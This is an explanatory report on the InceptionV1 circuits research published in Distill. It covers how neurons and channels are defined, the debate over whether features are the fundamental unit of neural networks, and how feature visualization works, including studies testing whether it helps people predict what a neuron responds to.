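# Single neurons as the unit of analysis in the InceptionV1 circuits research

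## InceptionV1 and what counts as a neuron in it

InceptionV1 is a neural network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. A team based mostly at Google built it for a competition in 2014. Between 2017 and 2021, a group of researchers, first at Google Brain and later at OpenAI, tried to work out what its internal parts compute and published their findings in Distill, an online machine learning journal. From 2020 the articles formed a series called the Circuits thread, which planned to go through the network neuron by neuron and try to understand each neuron and its connections to the others. This plan works only if a single neuron is usually a sensible thing to explain. The group had doubted this in its first Distill article, after finding a neuron that responded to both animal faces and car bodies.

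### The articles

Chris Olah co-wrote every article in the series, and ML Anthology, a bibliographic index, lists his co-authors.

- *Feature Visualization* (2017), November 7. Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert show how to make images that strongly excite a chosen part of a network.
- *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), March 6. Olah, Arvind Satyanarayan and five colleagues combine such images with other tools, including one that gathers neurons into groups.
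- *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), March 6. Shan Carter, Zan Armstrong, Schubert, Ian Johnson and Olah map the network's responses to a million photographs.
- *Zoom In* (2020), March 10. Olah, Nick Cammarata and four colleagues open the Circuits thread with three general claims, the first of which is about "features" and not about neurons.
- An overview of early vision, 2020. Olah and five colleagues sort all the neurons of the first five layers into families.
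- *Curve Detectors* (2020). Cammarata and five colleagues study ten neurons that respond to curved lines.
- *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (2020), December 8. Olah and four colleagues describe neurons that are transformed copies of one another.
- The articles of 2021: *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) on January 27, *Curve Circuits* (2021) on January 30, *Visualizing Weights* (2021) on February 4, *Branch Specialization* (2021) on April 5, and *Weight Banding*.

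*Zoom In* lists OpenAI as the employer of all six authors. The thread was an experiment in publishing as well as in research. Distill asked readers to treat the thread's contents as early-stage and exploratory, and invited comments from experts in neighboring fields. New articles faced a looser filter than ordinary peer review. The earlier authors in the thread decided which ones to include, and an outside editor stepped in only if they disagreed.

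### The network

Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) described the network in *Going Deeper with Convolutions* as GoogLeNet, a tribute to LeNet, an early image-recognition network by Yann LeCun. The network won the classification task of that year's ImageNet contest. ImageNet is a large collection of labeled photographs, and some of the contest's 1,000 classes are very similar, such as Siberian husky and Eskimo dog. Olah and colleagues count about a hundred classes that are kinds of dog, which helps explain why so many of the network's neurons relate to dogs.

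The input is a color photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, with three numbers for each pixel (red, green and blue). The first layer, conv2d0, takes a window of 7 by 7 pixels, multiplies each of the 147 numbers in it by a weight, and adds up the results. It repeats this with the same weights across the whole photograph, moving the window two pixels at a time. This operation is called a convolution, and each set of weights is called a filter. Each filter produces a 112 by 112 map of how well each patch of the photograph matches it. The first layer has 64 filters, so it produces 64 maps, which are called channels.

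Later layers do the same thing to the previous layer's maps. Each filter's window spans all the channels at once, so the filter can combine, say, a map of vertical edges with a map of green patches. The network learned the filters' weights from the labeled photographs during training.

One more step follows each sum. If *p* is the list of numbers in the window, *w* the list of weights and *b* a constant that also comes from training, then

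activation = max(0, *w* · *p* + *b*)

where *w* · *p* means: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products. The sum inside the brackets is the pre-activation. The rule that replaces a negative sum by zero is the ReLU (short for rectified linear unit), and it acts on each channel separately. Without some step of this kind a stack of layers would collapse into one big weighted sum, and depth would gain nothing. Szegedy and colleagues used ReLU after every convolution in the network. Its effect can be large. For one much-studied channel, 3b:379 (layer mixed3b, channel 379), *Curve Detectors* reports an average pre-activation of about −200, which ReLU turns into 0.

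After the first three layers the network consists of nine Inception blocks, which the Distill articles call mixed3a to mixed5b. Each block processes its input along four branches side by side:

- a convolution with a 1×1 window, which mixes the channels at a single position;
- a 1×1 convolution followed by a 3×3 convolution;
- a 1×1 convolution followed by a 5×5 convolution;
- a pooling step, which keeps the largest value in each small neighborhood, followed by a 1×1 convolution.

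The block then stacks the outputs of the four branches into one list of channels. In mixed3b the branches contribute 128, 192, 96 and 64 channels, for a total of 480. The 1×1 convolutions before the larger convolutions save computation by reducing the number of channels the larger ones have to process.

| Layer | Positions | Channels |
|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 112 × 112 | 64 |
| conv2d1 | 56 × 56 | 64 |
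| conv2d2 | 56 × 56 | 192 |
| mixed3a | 28 × 28 | 256 |
| mixed3b | 28 × 28 | 480 |
| mixed4a, 4b, 4c | 14 × 14 | 512 each |
| mixed4d | 14 × 14 | 528 |
| mixed4e | 14 × 14 | 832 |
| mixed5a | 7 × 7 | 832 |
| mixed5b | 7 × 7 | 1,024 |

Layers further down the table have smaller grids of positions and more channels. At the end, the network averages each of the 1,024 channels of mixed5b over its 49 positions, and a last set of weights converts those averages into a score for each of the 1,000 classes.

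A channel's number within its branch is arbitrary, but its branch is often related to what it detects. *Branch Specialization* reports that all 30 curve-related neurons in mixed3b are in the 5×5 branch, which holds only 96 of the layer's 480 channels. If neurons were assigned to branches at random, the chance of this would be less than one in 10<sup>20</sup>. In mixed3a, the 5×5 branch has a different specialty and contains all nine neurons that distinguish color from black and white. The larger window could be part of the cause, as the article notes, but window size alone would not explain why that branch groups curve neurons in one layer and color neurons in the other. The question is still open, and *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) reports similar specialization in mixed4a to mixed4e.

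*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* explains that InceptionV1 was chosen because its neurons seemed "unusually semantically meaningful", for reasons the group was still investigating. Choosing a network for this reason makes it a favorable case, so the group's later successes with it are weaker evidence about networks in general than successes with a randomly chosen network would be.

### The cube of activations

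For a given image, a layer outputs a block of numbers with three axes. Two axes give the position in the image and the third gives the channel. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* calls this block the cube of activations, although its sides are seldom equal. In mixed3b, it measures 28 by 28 by 480. Each cell holds one activation, the number that one filter produced for one patch of the image.

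A slice across the cube, at a fixed channel, is the map of a single filter and shows where the photograph matched that filter. A column through the cube, at a fixed position, lists what every filter produced for the same patch. This list is the activation vector at that position. In mixed4c it has 512 entries, and one photograph yields 196 such vectors, one for each position on the 14 by 14 grid. The patches overlap because each position in a middle layer depends on a good deal of the photograph around it.

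### Which of these is the neuron?

"Neuron" has had two meanings in this literature. In *Feature Visualization*'s table of things one might try to excite with an image, a "neuron" is a single cell of the activation cube, one channel at one position, and a "channel" is a whole slice. But the article's captions also use "neuron" where they give only a layer and a channel number, and most of its images come from exciting whole channels. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* follows the stricter usage, contrasting the "tens of thousands of neurons" in a layer with its hundreds of channels.

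In the Circuits thread, and in the rest of this report, a neuron is one channel of a convolutional layer, computed at every position in the image. The thread's home page on Distill lists "around 10,000 unique neurons" for InceptionV1, which must be a count of channels, because mixed3b alone has 376,320 cells. This usage is better for explaining what a neuron does. All 784 cells in one channel of mixed3b share the same weights, so they compute the same function on different patches, and an explanation of one applies to the rest. Cells at the borders are a slight exception, because their windows run off the edge of the image. Carter and his colleagues avoided positions near the edge when they collected vectors for their atlas.

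The number of neurons depends on which units are counted. The channels in the table of layers add up to 5,808, well short of 10,000. Part of the gap comes from the 1×1 convolutions that reduce the number of input channels inside the Inception blocks. By Szegedy and colleagues' figures, these convolutions have 1,472 output channels. Each is a weighted sum followed by ReLU, and by that standard each is a neuron. Adding them and the 1,000 class scores brings the total to 8,280, so the figure of 10,000 must include still other units or be rounded up generously.

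The circuits articles mostly leave out these squeezed channels. Olah and colleagues multiply the 1×1 weights by the weights of the larger convolution that follows and treat the product as one direct connection between two neurons in neighboring blocks, noting that this ignores a ReLU in between. Yet conv2d1 is also a 1×1 convolution in front of a larger one, and the articles name it and study its neurons. This isn't a mistake, but it means that going through the network "neuron by neuron" depends on an earlier choice about which intermediate results to study and which to treat as part of the connections.

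### A layer with three neurons

Suppose a layer had only three neurons, A, B and C. Neuron A responds to stripes, B to the color orange, and C to something that won't matter here. Three patches of a photograph might produce these activation vectors:

- a zebra's flank: (5, 0, 2)
- the peel of an orange: (0, 5, 2)
- a tiger's flank: (5, 5, 2)

Each vector is a point in three-dimensional space, where A measures how far east the point lies, B how far north, and C how far up. This space, called the layer's activation space, has one axis for each neuron, and a neuron's activation is the point's coordinate on that axis.

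We can also measure how far the point lies along lines other than the axes, such as to the north-east. A direction is a list of weights, one for each neuron, and its value for a given patch is the weighted sum of the activations. For example, the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) has a value of 3 for the zebra, 4 for the orange and 7 for the tiger, so it is highest where stripes and orange occur together. Weights can also be negative. The direction (0.6, −0.8, 0) has a value of 3 for the zebra, −4 for the orange and −1 for the tiger, which makes it a rough detector of stripes that are not orange. A single neuron is a direction in which one weight is 1 and all the others are 0, so neuron A is (1, 0, 0).

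Researchers can use directions to redescribe the numbers, but the network also computes with them. A neuron in the next layer with a 1×1 window takes a weighted sum of A, B and C at one position, adds its constant and applies ReLU. (A neuron with a 3×3 window adds together nine such sums, one for each position.) With weights of 0.6, −0.8 and 0 and a constant of zero, the 1×1 neuron responds to only one of the three patches, the zebra's flank. No single neuron in the layer below does this, since A responds just as strongly to the tiger. So later layers can use information that no single neuron in the layer below represents on its own.

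The real layers work the same way with more axes. Mixed4c has 512 neurons and so 512 axes, but unlimited possible directions. Olah and colleagues defined a feature as a direction, yet spent most of their time on individual neurons. *Curve Detectors* points out that InceptionV1 had no explicit incentive to form meaningful neurons, since its task was only to classify photographs correctly. One reason to study the axes anyway is that ReLU acts on each of them separately and on no other direction. Another is that they make a finite list, which Distill's home page for the thread describes as short enough for a group of people to get through. This second reason makes the axes convenient to study, but doesn't show that they are the right things to explain.

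## The claim that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks

Olah and colleagues built *Zoom In* around three claims about neural networks in general, not only InceptionV1. Claim 1 is that features are "the fundamental unit of neural networks," that they correspond to directions, and that people can rigorously study and understand them. Claim 2 is that weights connect features into circuits, which people can also rigorously study and understand. Claim 3 is that similar features and circuits form in different networks trained on different tasks. Olah and colleagues thought their research program could survive if Claim 3 were false, but not if Claim 1 or Claim 2 were.

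### Features and neurons

Claim 1 doesn't mention neurons, but "Zoom In" discusses them in a note on the word "direction". The note says that it is often most helpful to talk about individual neurons, but that other combinations of neurons are sometimes more useful, especially when neurons are polysemantic (when they respond to several unrelated things). Single neurons are therefore the usual unit of analysis, and a polysemantic neuron does not refute the claim. "Zoom In" itself describes one, 4e:55, which responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

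Their glossary has four entries that matter here:

- A feature is "a scalar function of the input", which means anything that turns an image into a single number.
- A meaningful feature genuinely responds to a property that one can put into words, such as the presence of a curve or a floppy ear. It may be noisy or imperfect.
- A pure feature responds to only one latent variable. A latent variable is a hidden fact about the scene that helps to explain the pixels, such as whether there is a car in it.
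- A polysemantic feature responds to several unrelated latent variables.

4e:55 is a feature by these definitions, because it turns an image into a number. Claim 1 would then count this cat-and-car detector as a fundamental unit, which is surely not what the authors meant. Just below the claim, they write that networks consist of "meaningful, understandable features", which is the statement their examples support.

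Even "meaningful" doesn't quite exclude the neuron 4e:55, since "contains part of a cat or the front of a car" is a property one can put into words. Only purity excludes it, and purity depends on which things we count as related. "Zoom In" accepts a neuron that responds to dog heads facing left or right, because both are dog heads. That judgment is sensible, but it relies on what we know about dogs and cars as well as on measurements of the network.

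### What "fundamental unit" could mean

There are at least four things the phrase could mean, and the neuron is a better candidate for some of them than for others.

"Fundamental unit" could mean the unit in which the network computes. The neuron is a strong candidate because ReLU is applied to each neuron separately. The weight is another. *Visualizing Weights* compares weights to the compiled instructions of a computer program and calls them "the fundamental thing you want to understand". In that comparison, neurons are more like the program's variables. *Zoom In* doesn't argue that features are the unit of computation.

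"Fundamental unit" could mean the unit that carries a single meaning. "Zoom In" argues for this reading at the greatest length. Its examples are neurons that detect curves, neurons that detect a change from fine detail to blur, and a neuron that detects dog heads. But the argument doesn't require the unit to be a neuron. In the three-neuron layer described earlier, the direction for stripes that are not orange also has a meaning one can state.

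A third reading is that features are the parts that make up circuits. Here they qualify by definition, because the authors define a circuit as a set of features and the weights between them. They also give a formula for the weight between any two directions. If *W* is the table of weights from one layer to the next, *u* a direction in the lower layer and *v* a direction in the upper one, then

weight from *u* to *v* = the sum of *u*<sub>i</sub> × *W*<sub>ij</sub> × *v*<sub>j</sub> over all pairs of neurons i and j

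Suppose the upper layer has two neurons, D and E. Neuron A excites D with a weight of 2, B excites E with a weight of 1, and all other weights are zero. The weight from the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) to the direction (0.6, 0.8) is then 0.6 × 2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 1 × 0.8 = 1.36. Between two single neurons, the formula gives the ordinary weight, such as 2 from A to D. One can therefore draw a circuit between any directions, whether or not they are meaningful. The result is less exact for directions in the upper layer that combine several neurons, because ReLU acts on D and E separately before their outputs are combined.

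Finally, the phrase could mean the unit most useful to a researcher. *Zoom In* presents its claims both as "empirical claims about the nature of neural networks" and as "normative claims about how it's useful to understand them". The empirical claims could be true and the normative ones false, for example if features exist but are too hard to find for anyone to use. *Zoom In* doesn't separate the evidence for the two kinds of claim.

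### The comparison with cells

Olah and colleagues modeled their three claims on three that the biologist Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Schwann held that the cell is the unit of structure, physiology and organization in living things, that it is both a distinct entity and a building block, and that cells form in much the way crystals do. Biologists kept the first two claims, but the third was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues call their own claims speculative, but they saw value in stating a strong version of a belief even if it may turn out to be false.

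The analogy with cells fits neurons better than it fits features. A cell has a membrane, so biologists who disagree about what it does can still agree on where it ends. A neuron has an equally clear boundary, but directions vary continuously, so we need some further test to pick out the ones that are features, such as whether they are meaningful.

### What would count against the claim

If a feature is any scalar function of the input, then the brightness of the top left pixel and the number of dogs in the photograph are both features, and no observation could show that networks lack features. Adding that features correspond to directions doesn't help much, because every layer has directions, including an untrained layer with random weights. Olah later made a similar complaint in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022) about researchers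 who define a feature as any function of the input. Under that definition, any mixture of features is also a feature, but he thought a car detector was importantly different from a "car and cat detector".

Two statements in *Zoom In* do have content. One is that "the typical case" is for neurons, or "in some cases" other directions, to be understandable. A critic could test the part about neurons by drawing some at random and counting how many resist explanation, though the paper doesn't give an expected proportion. The part about other directions makes the statement harder to test, because a researcher who fails to understand a neuron can keep searching through unlimited directions until one seems meaningful. A fair test would have to fix in advance how to choose the directions.

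The other statement is that the weights between understood neurons make sense. For example, one neuron in mixed4c detects cars, and its weights make it respond to wheels at the bottom of its input window and car windows at the top. This evidence is more persuasive than a picture of what excites a neuron, because the weights were set by training and not chosen by the researchers. If the researchers had badly misread the neurons, they would have no reason to find wheels below windows. The evidence covers only the larger weights, though. *Visualizing Weights* mentions a long tail of small weights that is impractical to go through, and the researchers don't know how much of the explanation lies there.

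Olah and colleagues also proposed a way to make such accounts falsifiable. Anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change if its weights are edited. For example, they describe two mirrored pathways that span three layers of InceptionV1, one for dog heads facing left and one for dog heads facing right. Each inhibits the other, and both excite later neurons that respond to heads facing either way. If this is right, setting the inhibiting weights to zero should make the detectors for left-facing heads respond more to heads facing right. If nothing changes, the account is wrong or incomplete.

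The authors planned to test the dog circuit by editing its weights, but no later article in the thread is about that circuit. They did something similar with curve detectors, where they set all the weights by hand and the resulting neurons largely mimicked the originals.

A test like this bears on one circuit at a time. If the edit to the dog circuit had a surprising effect, researchers could revise their account of those neurons and keep Claim 1. Only a long run of failures would count heavily against the claim. The prediction also has to be about a feature, such as dog heads, because anyone can calculate how a changed weight alters a pre-activation for given inputs without knowing what the neurons detect.

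### The case against meaningful features

In 2020 researchers disagreed about whether meaningful features existed. According to Olah and colleagues, many thought it almost trivial that meaningful neurons exist, while many others believed the reported cases were mistakes. Only part of this disagreement had appeared in published work.

Some of the doubts came from evidence that networks rely more on texture than on shape. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made images whose shape and texture suggested different classes, including a cat with an elephant's skin. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9% for that image, and its next two guesses were a lemur and a black swan. This is good evidence that networks can classify objects without relying on shape in the way people do. But the same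 architecture learned to rely on shape when the researchers trained it on a stylized version of ImageNet, so the architecture did not make the bias inevitable.

The result is also weaker evidence against Claim 1 than it may seem. Elephant skin can be described in words, so a neuron that detects it has a meaningful feature. The result does count against calling such a neuron an "elephant detector". Olah and colleagues remark that people lacked clear language to distinguish an object detector from a texture detector that is highly correlated with an object.

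Patterns that people can't perceive are a more serious problem. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and others argued that networks pick up such patterns and that the patterns do help to predict the right class. A neuron that detected one would have a feature in the glossary's sense, and the network might depend on that feature, but nobody could say what it was. If networks worked mostly this way, the claim that they consist of understandable features would be false.

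Other critics accepted that some neurons are selective but doubted that these neurons matter much. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured how strongly a channel prefers one class of image:

selectivity = (*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b*)

Here *a* is the channel's average activation on its favorite class and *b* is its average on all the others. A channel that averages 3 on its favorite class and 1 elsewhere scores 0.5. They then set channels to zero (ablation) and measured how much worse the network performed. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation between selectivity and importance was −0.428, so more selective channels tended to matter less. In a ResNet trained on ImageNet, removing highly selective channels did no more damage than removing others.

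The main weakness of this evidence against Claim 1 is that it concerns selectivity for classes, and Morcos and colleagues state that they did not examine selectivity for features. Curves occur in cups, wheels and dogs, so a perfect curve detector could have a low class selectivity score. Their measure of importance also met with objections. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) confirmed that removing one unit barely changes overall accuracy, but found that it can greatly reduce accuracy on particular classes, and that selectivity predicts this reduction reasonably well. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) adds that ablation can mislead when several units do the same job, because the others make up for the missing one. So a small drop in accuracy doesn't show that a neuron was unimportant, let alone meaningless.

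The remaining worry is that researchers misread neurons. Leavitt and Morcos made this case in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), seven months after *Zoom In*, which they cited among works that make claims based solely on visualization or qualitative properties. They argued that a striking picture can give researchers a strong feeling of understanding whether or not it is faithful to the network, and that looking at examples invites cherry-picking and can act as a "Rorschach test".

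Their best illustration comes from saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a network's decision. Adebayo and others had found that many saliency methods gave nearly the same map after they replaced the network's learned weights with random ones. People had found the maps convincing because they traced the edges of objects. The word "solely" is unfair to *Zoom In*, which also argued from artificial test images and from weights. But the example suggests that researchers who inspect neurons should also test whether the same people, looking just as hard, would find meanings in a network with random weights.

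### Thousands of hours

One of Olah and colleagues' two replies to the sceptics was to examine a few neurons so thoroughly that nobody could reasonably doubt they were meaningful. For curve detectors they offered seven separate arguments, which they thought met the standards of evidence in neuroscience. If those arguments succeed, they refute the claim that no neuron beyond the simplest edge detectors is meaningful. But they can't show that most neurons are meaningful, because the researchers didn't pick curve detectors at random.

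*Zoom In* bases its claim about most neurons on experience. It reports that "thousands of hours of studying individual neurons" led the researchers to believe that the typical neuron is understandable. This deserves some weight, because people who have looked at a great many neurons are likely to know about common kinds of failure, and these researchers reported failures, including neuron 4e:55. The neurons that detect a change from fine detail to blur also confused them at first, and only later seemed simple. A sceptic who gave up on such a neuron after a few minutes would have wrongly called it meaningless.

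Still, readers don't learn how many neurons the researchers tried to explain, how many they gave up on, or whether a second person would have independently reached the same explanations. The hours of work were also too few for close study of every neuron. If there were 5,000 hours, spread evenly over some 10,000 neurons, each neuron would get half an hour. Persistence can help researchers find an explanation, but someone who keeps looking until one turns up may also find one where none exists. To test whether an explanation is real, the researcher has to use it to predict the neuron's response to new images.

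"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" anticipates some of this criticism. It acknowledges a worry that the field's work is too qualitative, and answers that the discovery of cells was a qualitative result too. That is a fair defense of publishing such work early, but it doesn't help us estimate how many neurons are understandable.

### Later versions of the claim

By 2022 Olah had moved to Anthropic, an AI company, and was less sure how to define a feature. He preferred to define features as the "independent units" into which one can decompose a network's activations, whether or not humans understand them. This definition drops the requirement that someone can put a feature into words. It also relies more on the word "independent", which he admitted was fuzzy.

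In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), including Olah, split the old claim into separate hypotheses, including that a network's activations can be described in terms of features that make sense independently of each other, and that each feature corresponds to a direction. They expected both to hold widely, but expected features to line up with single neurons only some of the time. Their preferred working definition of a feature was a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. This still defines features in terms of single neurons, but those neurons may exist only in a hypothetical larger network. They called the definition slightly circular and noted that it helps little with features that nobody has yet seen in a dedicated neuron.

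Anthropic's later work on language models moved further away from neurons. *Decomposing language models into understandable components* presents weighted combinations of neurons, which it calls features, as "better units of analysis than individual neurons". *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, still discusses features as fundamental units of representation but calls the concept "central yet elusive". In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) challenged the idea that sparse autoencoders, the leading method for finding such combinations, arrive at one correct set.

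A researcher at Google DeepMind raised a more basic doubt in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*. The essay separates a weak hypothesis, that networks represent some or many features as directions, from a strong one, that they represent all or nearly all features this way. Good examples support the weak hypothesis, but no number of them establishes the strong one. It is also unclear what counts as a single feature. "Dog" might be one concept or a compound of many breeds, and this is hard to settle in a network that has to distinguish about a hundred breeds.

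The essay also questions whether features are more fundamental than circuits. A chess program might move its knights correctly without any direction that represents the rule for how knights move, because many small mechanisms together produce legal moves. In that case, circuits would be fundamental, and features would be by-products that appear only in some places.

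## Feature visualization: images made to excite one neuron

Feature visualization is a way to study a neuron without photographs. A program starts from random noise and changes it little by little until the chosen neuron responds strongly. With photographs, a researcher has to guess what the neuron responds to. Those that excite a curve detector, for example, contain cups, wheels and tabletops as well as curves. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert published visualizations of every channel in InceptionV1 with *Feature Visualization*. The Circuits articles relied on such images, so the case for meaningful neurons depends partly on what the images can show.

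### Climbing the gradient

For any image, a computer can calculate how much a neuron's activation would change if one number in the image rose slightly. The full list of these rates is the gradient. For a color image of 224 by 224 pixels it has 150,528 entries. Training a network involves the same kind of calculation, but there the weights change. Here the weights stay fixed and the image changes:

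1. Fill the image with random noise.
2. Run the network on it and average the chosen neuron's activation over all positions.
3. Calculate the gradient of this average with respect to the image.
4. Move the image a small step in the direction of the gradient and go back to step 2.

If *x* is the image, *a* the average activation and *η* the size of the step, each round makes the change

*x* ← *x* + *η* × ∂*a*/∂*x*

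A first-layer neuron at a single position is the simplest case. Its pre-activation is *w* · *p* + *b*, so the gradient with respect to the patch *p* is the weights *w*. Each step adds a little of *w* to the patch, and the noise slowly turns into a picture of the filter. In later layers the gradient also depends on the current image, so the program has to recalculate it at each step. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) points out that gradient ascent reaches only a local maximum. No small change to the final image would excite the neuron more, but a very different image might.

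The average in step 2 is the "channel objective". Every position counts equally, so the same pattern often repeats across the whole picture.

### Suppressing the noise

Following these steps literally produces an image full of noise and fine, meaningless patterns that the network still responds to strongly. *Feature Visualization* relates these patterns to adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a classifier fail. It says their origin isn't fully understood, but suggests that layers that skip positions may be responsible. Because conv2d0 moves its window two pixels at a time, a pixel away from the edges falls inside 9, 12 or 16 windows depending on its position, so the gradient tends to be larger for some pixels than for their neighbors. This produces a checkerboard pattern, and pooling has a similar effect.

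One remedy is to penalize differences between neighboring pixels, or to blur the image a little at every step. This also weakens real edges, which many neurons detect. A filter that blurs while preserving edges works slightly better.

Another remedy is to keep moving the image. In the 2017 article, before each of 2,560 steps, the program randomly shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, resized it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees, and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. This gives little advantage to a pattern that excites the neuron only when it lines up exactly with the network's grid of windows.

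The main technical contribution of "Feature Visualization" was to have the program adjust an image's Fourier representation instead of its pixels. This representation describes the image as a sum of waves of brightness. Some waves are broad, such as a slow change from light to dark across the picture, and some are fine, such as an alternation from one pixel to the next. In photographs the broad waves are much stronger. The program adjusts the waves on a scale that gives every frequency equal energy, so each step changes the broad waves a lot and the fine ones only a little. The method also optimizes combinations of red, green and blue that vary independently, based on measurements of how the three colors vary together in the training photographs.

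Changing the coordinates doesn't change which images are local maxima, but it can change which one the climb reaches. *Feature Visualization* leaves open whether the new coordinates only sped up the climb or also favored some results over others. Ordinary climbing kept improving the images when given many more steps, which suggests that it is just slow. But the new coordinates reduced the fine patterns even with every other remedy switched off, so some of the smoothness of a visualization may come from the method and not from the neuron.

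The most realistic pictures come from a stronger constraint, a learned prior. A researcher trains a second network to generate realistic images and searches only among the images it can produce. The authors preferred weaker constraints because, with a learned prior, nobody can be sure which parts of the picture come from the neuron and which from the generator. If the generator never produces a dog's head without a body, a neuron that detects heads will seem to detect whole dogs. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a related problem in recent methods that search for a text prompt and pass it to an image generator. Turning an image into a prompt loses some information for the network's final classes, which have names, and much more for units inside the network.

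### Several images of one neuron

A single optimization run produces one image, which is misleading if the neuron responds to several things. *Feature Visualization* therefore optimizes several images together and adds a "diversity term" that favors differences between them.

To compare images, the authors borrowed a measure from artistic style transfer, a technique for repainting one picture in the style of another. For each image they take the activations of one layer, multiply the activations of filters *i* and *j* at every position, and add up the products:

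*G*<sub>ij</sub> = Σ<sub>x,y</sub> layer[*x*, *y*, *i*] × layer[*x*, *y*, *j*]

The table *G* is called a Gram matrix. It records which filters respond together, but not where in the image they do so. The diversity term then compares the tables of every pair of images *a* and *b*:

*C* = −Σ<sub>a</sub> Σ<sub>b≠a</sub> (vec(*G*<sub>a</sub>) · vec(*G*<sub>b</sub>)) / (‖vec(*G*<sub>a</sub>)‖ ‖vec(*G*<sub>b</sub>)‖)

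The function vec flattens a table into a list, and the double bars give the list's Euclidean length. The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 when they are proportional and 0 when they are orthogonal. Because of the minus sign, *C* rises as the images become less alike. The program maximizes *C* together with the activation.

For example, a layer might have two filters and two positions. In image A, the first filter has an activation of 1 on the left and 0 on the right, and the second has the reverse. The Gram matrix, written as a list, is (1, 0, 0, 1). In image B, both filters have 1 on the left and 0 on the right, which gives (1, 1, 1, 1). The cosine similarity between the two lists is 2 / (√2 × 2), or about 0.71. Each filter is equally active in both images, but the similarity is below 1 because the filters respond at the same place only in B.

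For neuron 4a:97, the diversity term produced four different images, all curvy. For 5a:9, it produced images of several kinds of ball. In both cases a single description fits all the images, and the extra images show how broad that description has to be.

For neuron 4a:143, a more diverse set of images changed the authors' interpretation. The single image showed two eyes and only downward curves, which suggested a detector for the tops of dogs' heads. Some of the diverse images had no eyes, and one had upward curves. The authors concluded that the neuron responds mostly to the texture of fur and checked this against photographs. One photograph that excited the neuron showed a spoon with a color and texture like dog fur. A reader with only the first image would have mistaken a texture detector for an object detector, the same confusion that arose in the debate about elephant skin.

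The diversity term pushes a neuron's images to differ, which can introduce unrelated details, such as eyes, and divide the neuron's responses in unnatural ways. One might want the images for 5a:9 to separate soccer balls cleanly from golf and tennis balls, but they don't. The term also can't show whether several images, such as the cats, foxes and cars it produced for 4e:55, represent one thing or many.

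### What a visualization can show

The main argument for these images, made in *Feature Visualization*, is that optimization separates the causes of a neuron's behavior from things that merely correlate with those causes. Dogs' eyes nearly always appear in photographs together with dogs' faces, so photographs may not reveal which of the two a neuron detects. A visualization starts without such correlations, so whatever appears in it must be there because it raised the neuron's activation.

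The argument holds for the basic procedure, in which only the gradient changes the image, but that procedure produces noise. Once the program also rewards smoothness, robustness to shifts or diversity, parts of the image may come from those added rewards, as the stray eyes show.

Researchers also decide when to stop the optimization and which image to publish. For one illustration in *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) used the number of steps that looked best, and remarked that there is no principled way to choose. Researchers can't always rely on activation to make the choice. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applied the method to a model of human brain responses and made several images for an area known to respond to faces. The image with the highest activation was not clearly the most face-like, and the paper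 recommends choosing by eye. That is sensible for illustrating a known preference, but risky when researchers are trying to discover one.

A visualization also shows only one extreme of a neuron's behavior. The neuron might respond fairly strongly to something that isn't in the image.

Geirhos and colleagues found that feature visualizations usually cause much larger activations than photographs do. They also trained a small network to distinguish photographs from visualizations, including unfinished ones, and it was right 99.49% of the time. A researcher who uses a visualization to make a claim about photographs is therefore extrapolating from outside the range of natural images, and needs evidence that the extrapolation works.

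### Do the images help people predict a neuron?

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this directly with InceptionV1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. A participant saw nine images that strongly excite a neuron and nine that excite it least, then chose which of two new photographs would also excite it strongly. One photograph had an extremely high activation and the other an extremely low one. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

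The ten participants in the first experiment chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic images made by the 2017 method and 92% of the time with photographs. Their correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster on average with photographs, which the researchers had intended only as a baseline. In a second experiment with 23 participants, the gap was wider, and people who knew about such networks did no better than people who didn't.

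The task is about photographs, which may give photographs an unfair advantage over visualizations. Borowski and colleagues reply that researchers mostly want to explain how neurons respond to natural images. That focus narrows the result, since a visualization could still be the better guide to artificial inputs.

The same study is relevant to the concern that researchers show only their best neurons. Participants did slightly better on neurons selected as interpretable for the 2017 paper than on random ones, but the difference was not statistically significant, and there were too few participants to prove that the two groups are equal. Still, the high scores on random neurons are some evidence that neurons with a recognizable preference are common in InceptionV1, so the results count against the synthetic images more than against the neurons.

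In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested whether feature visualizations help people understand what causes a neuron to activate. They took a photograph that strongly excites a neuron and made two copies, each with a 90-by-90-pixel square covered. The square was placed to reduce the activation as much as possible in one copy and as little as possible in the other. Participants had to pick the copy that excited the neuron more. Someone who knows that a neuron detects dogs' eyes, and not whole faces, should do well at this.

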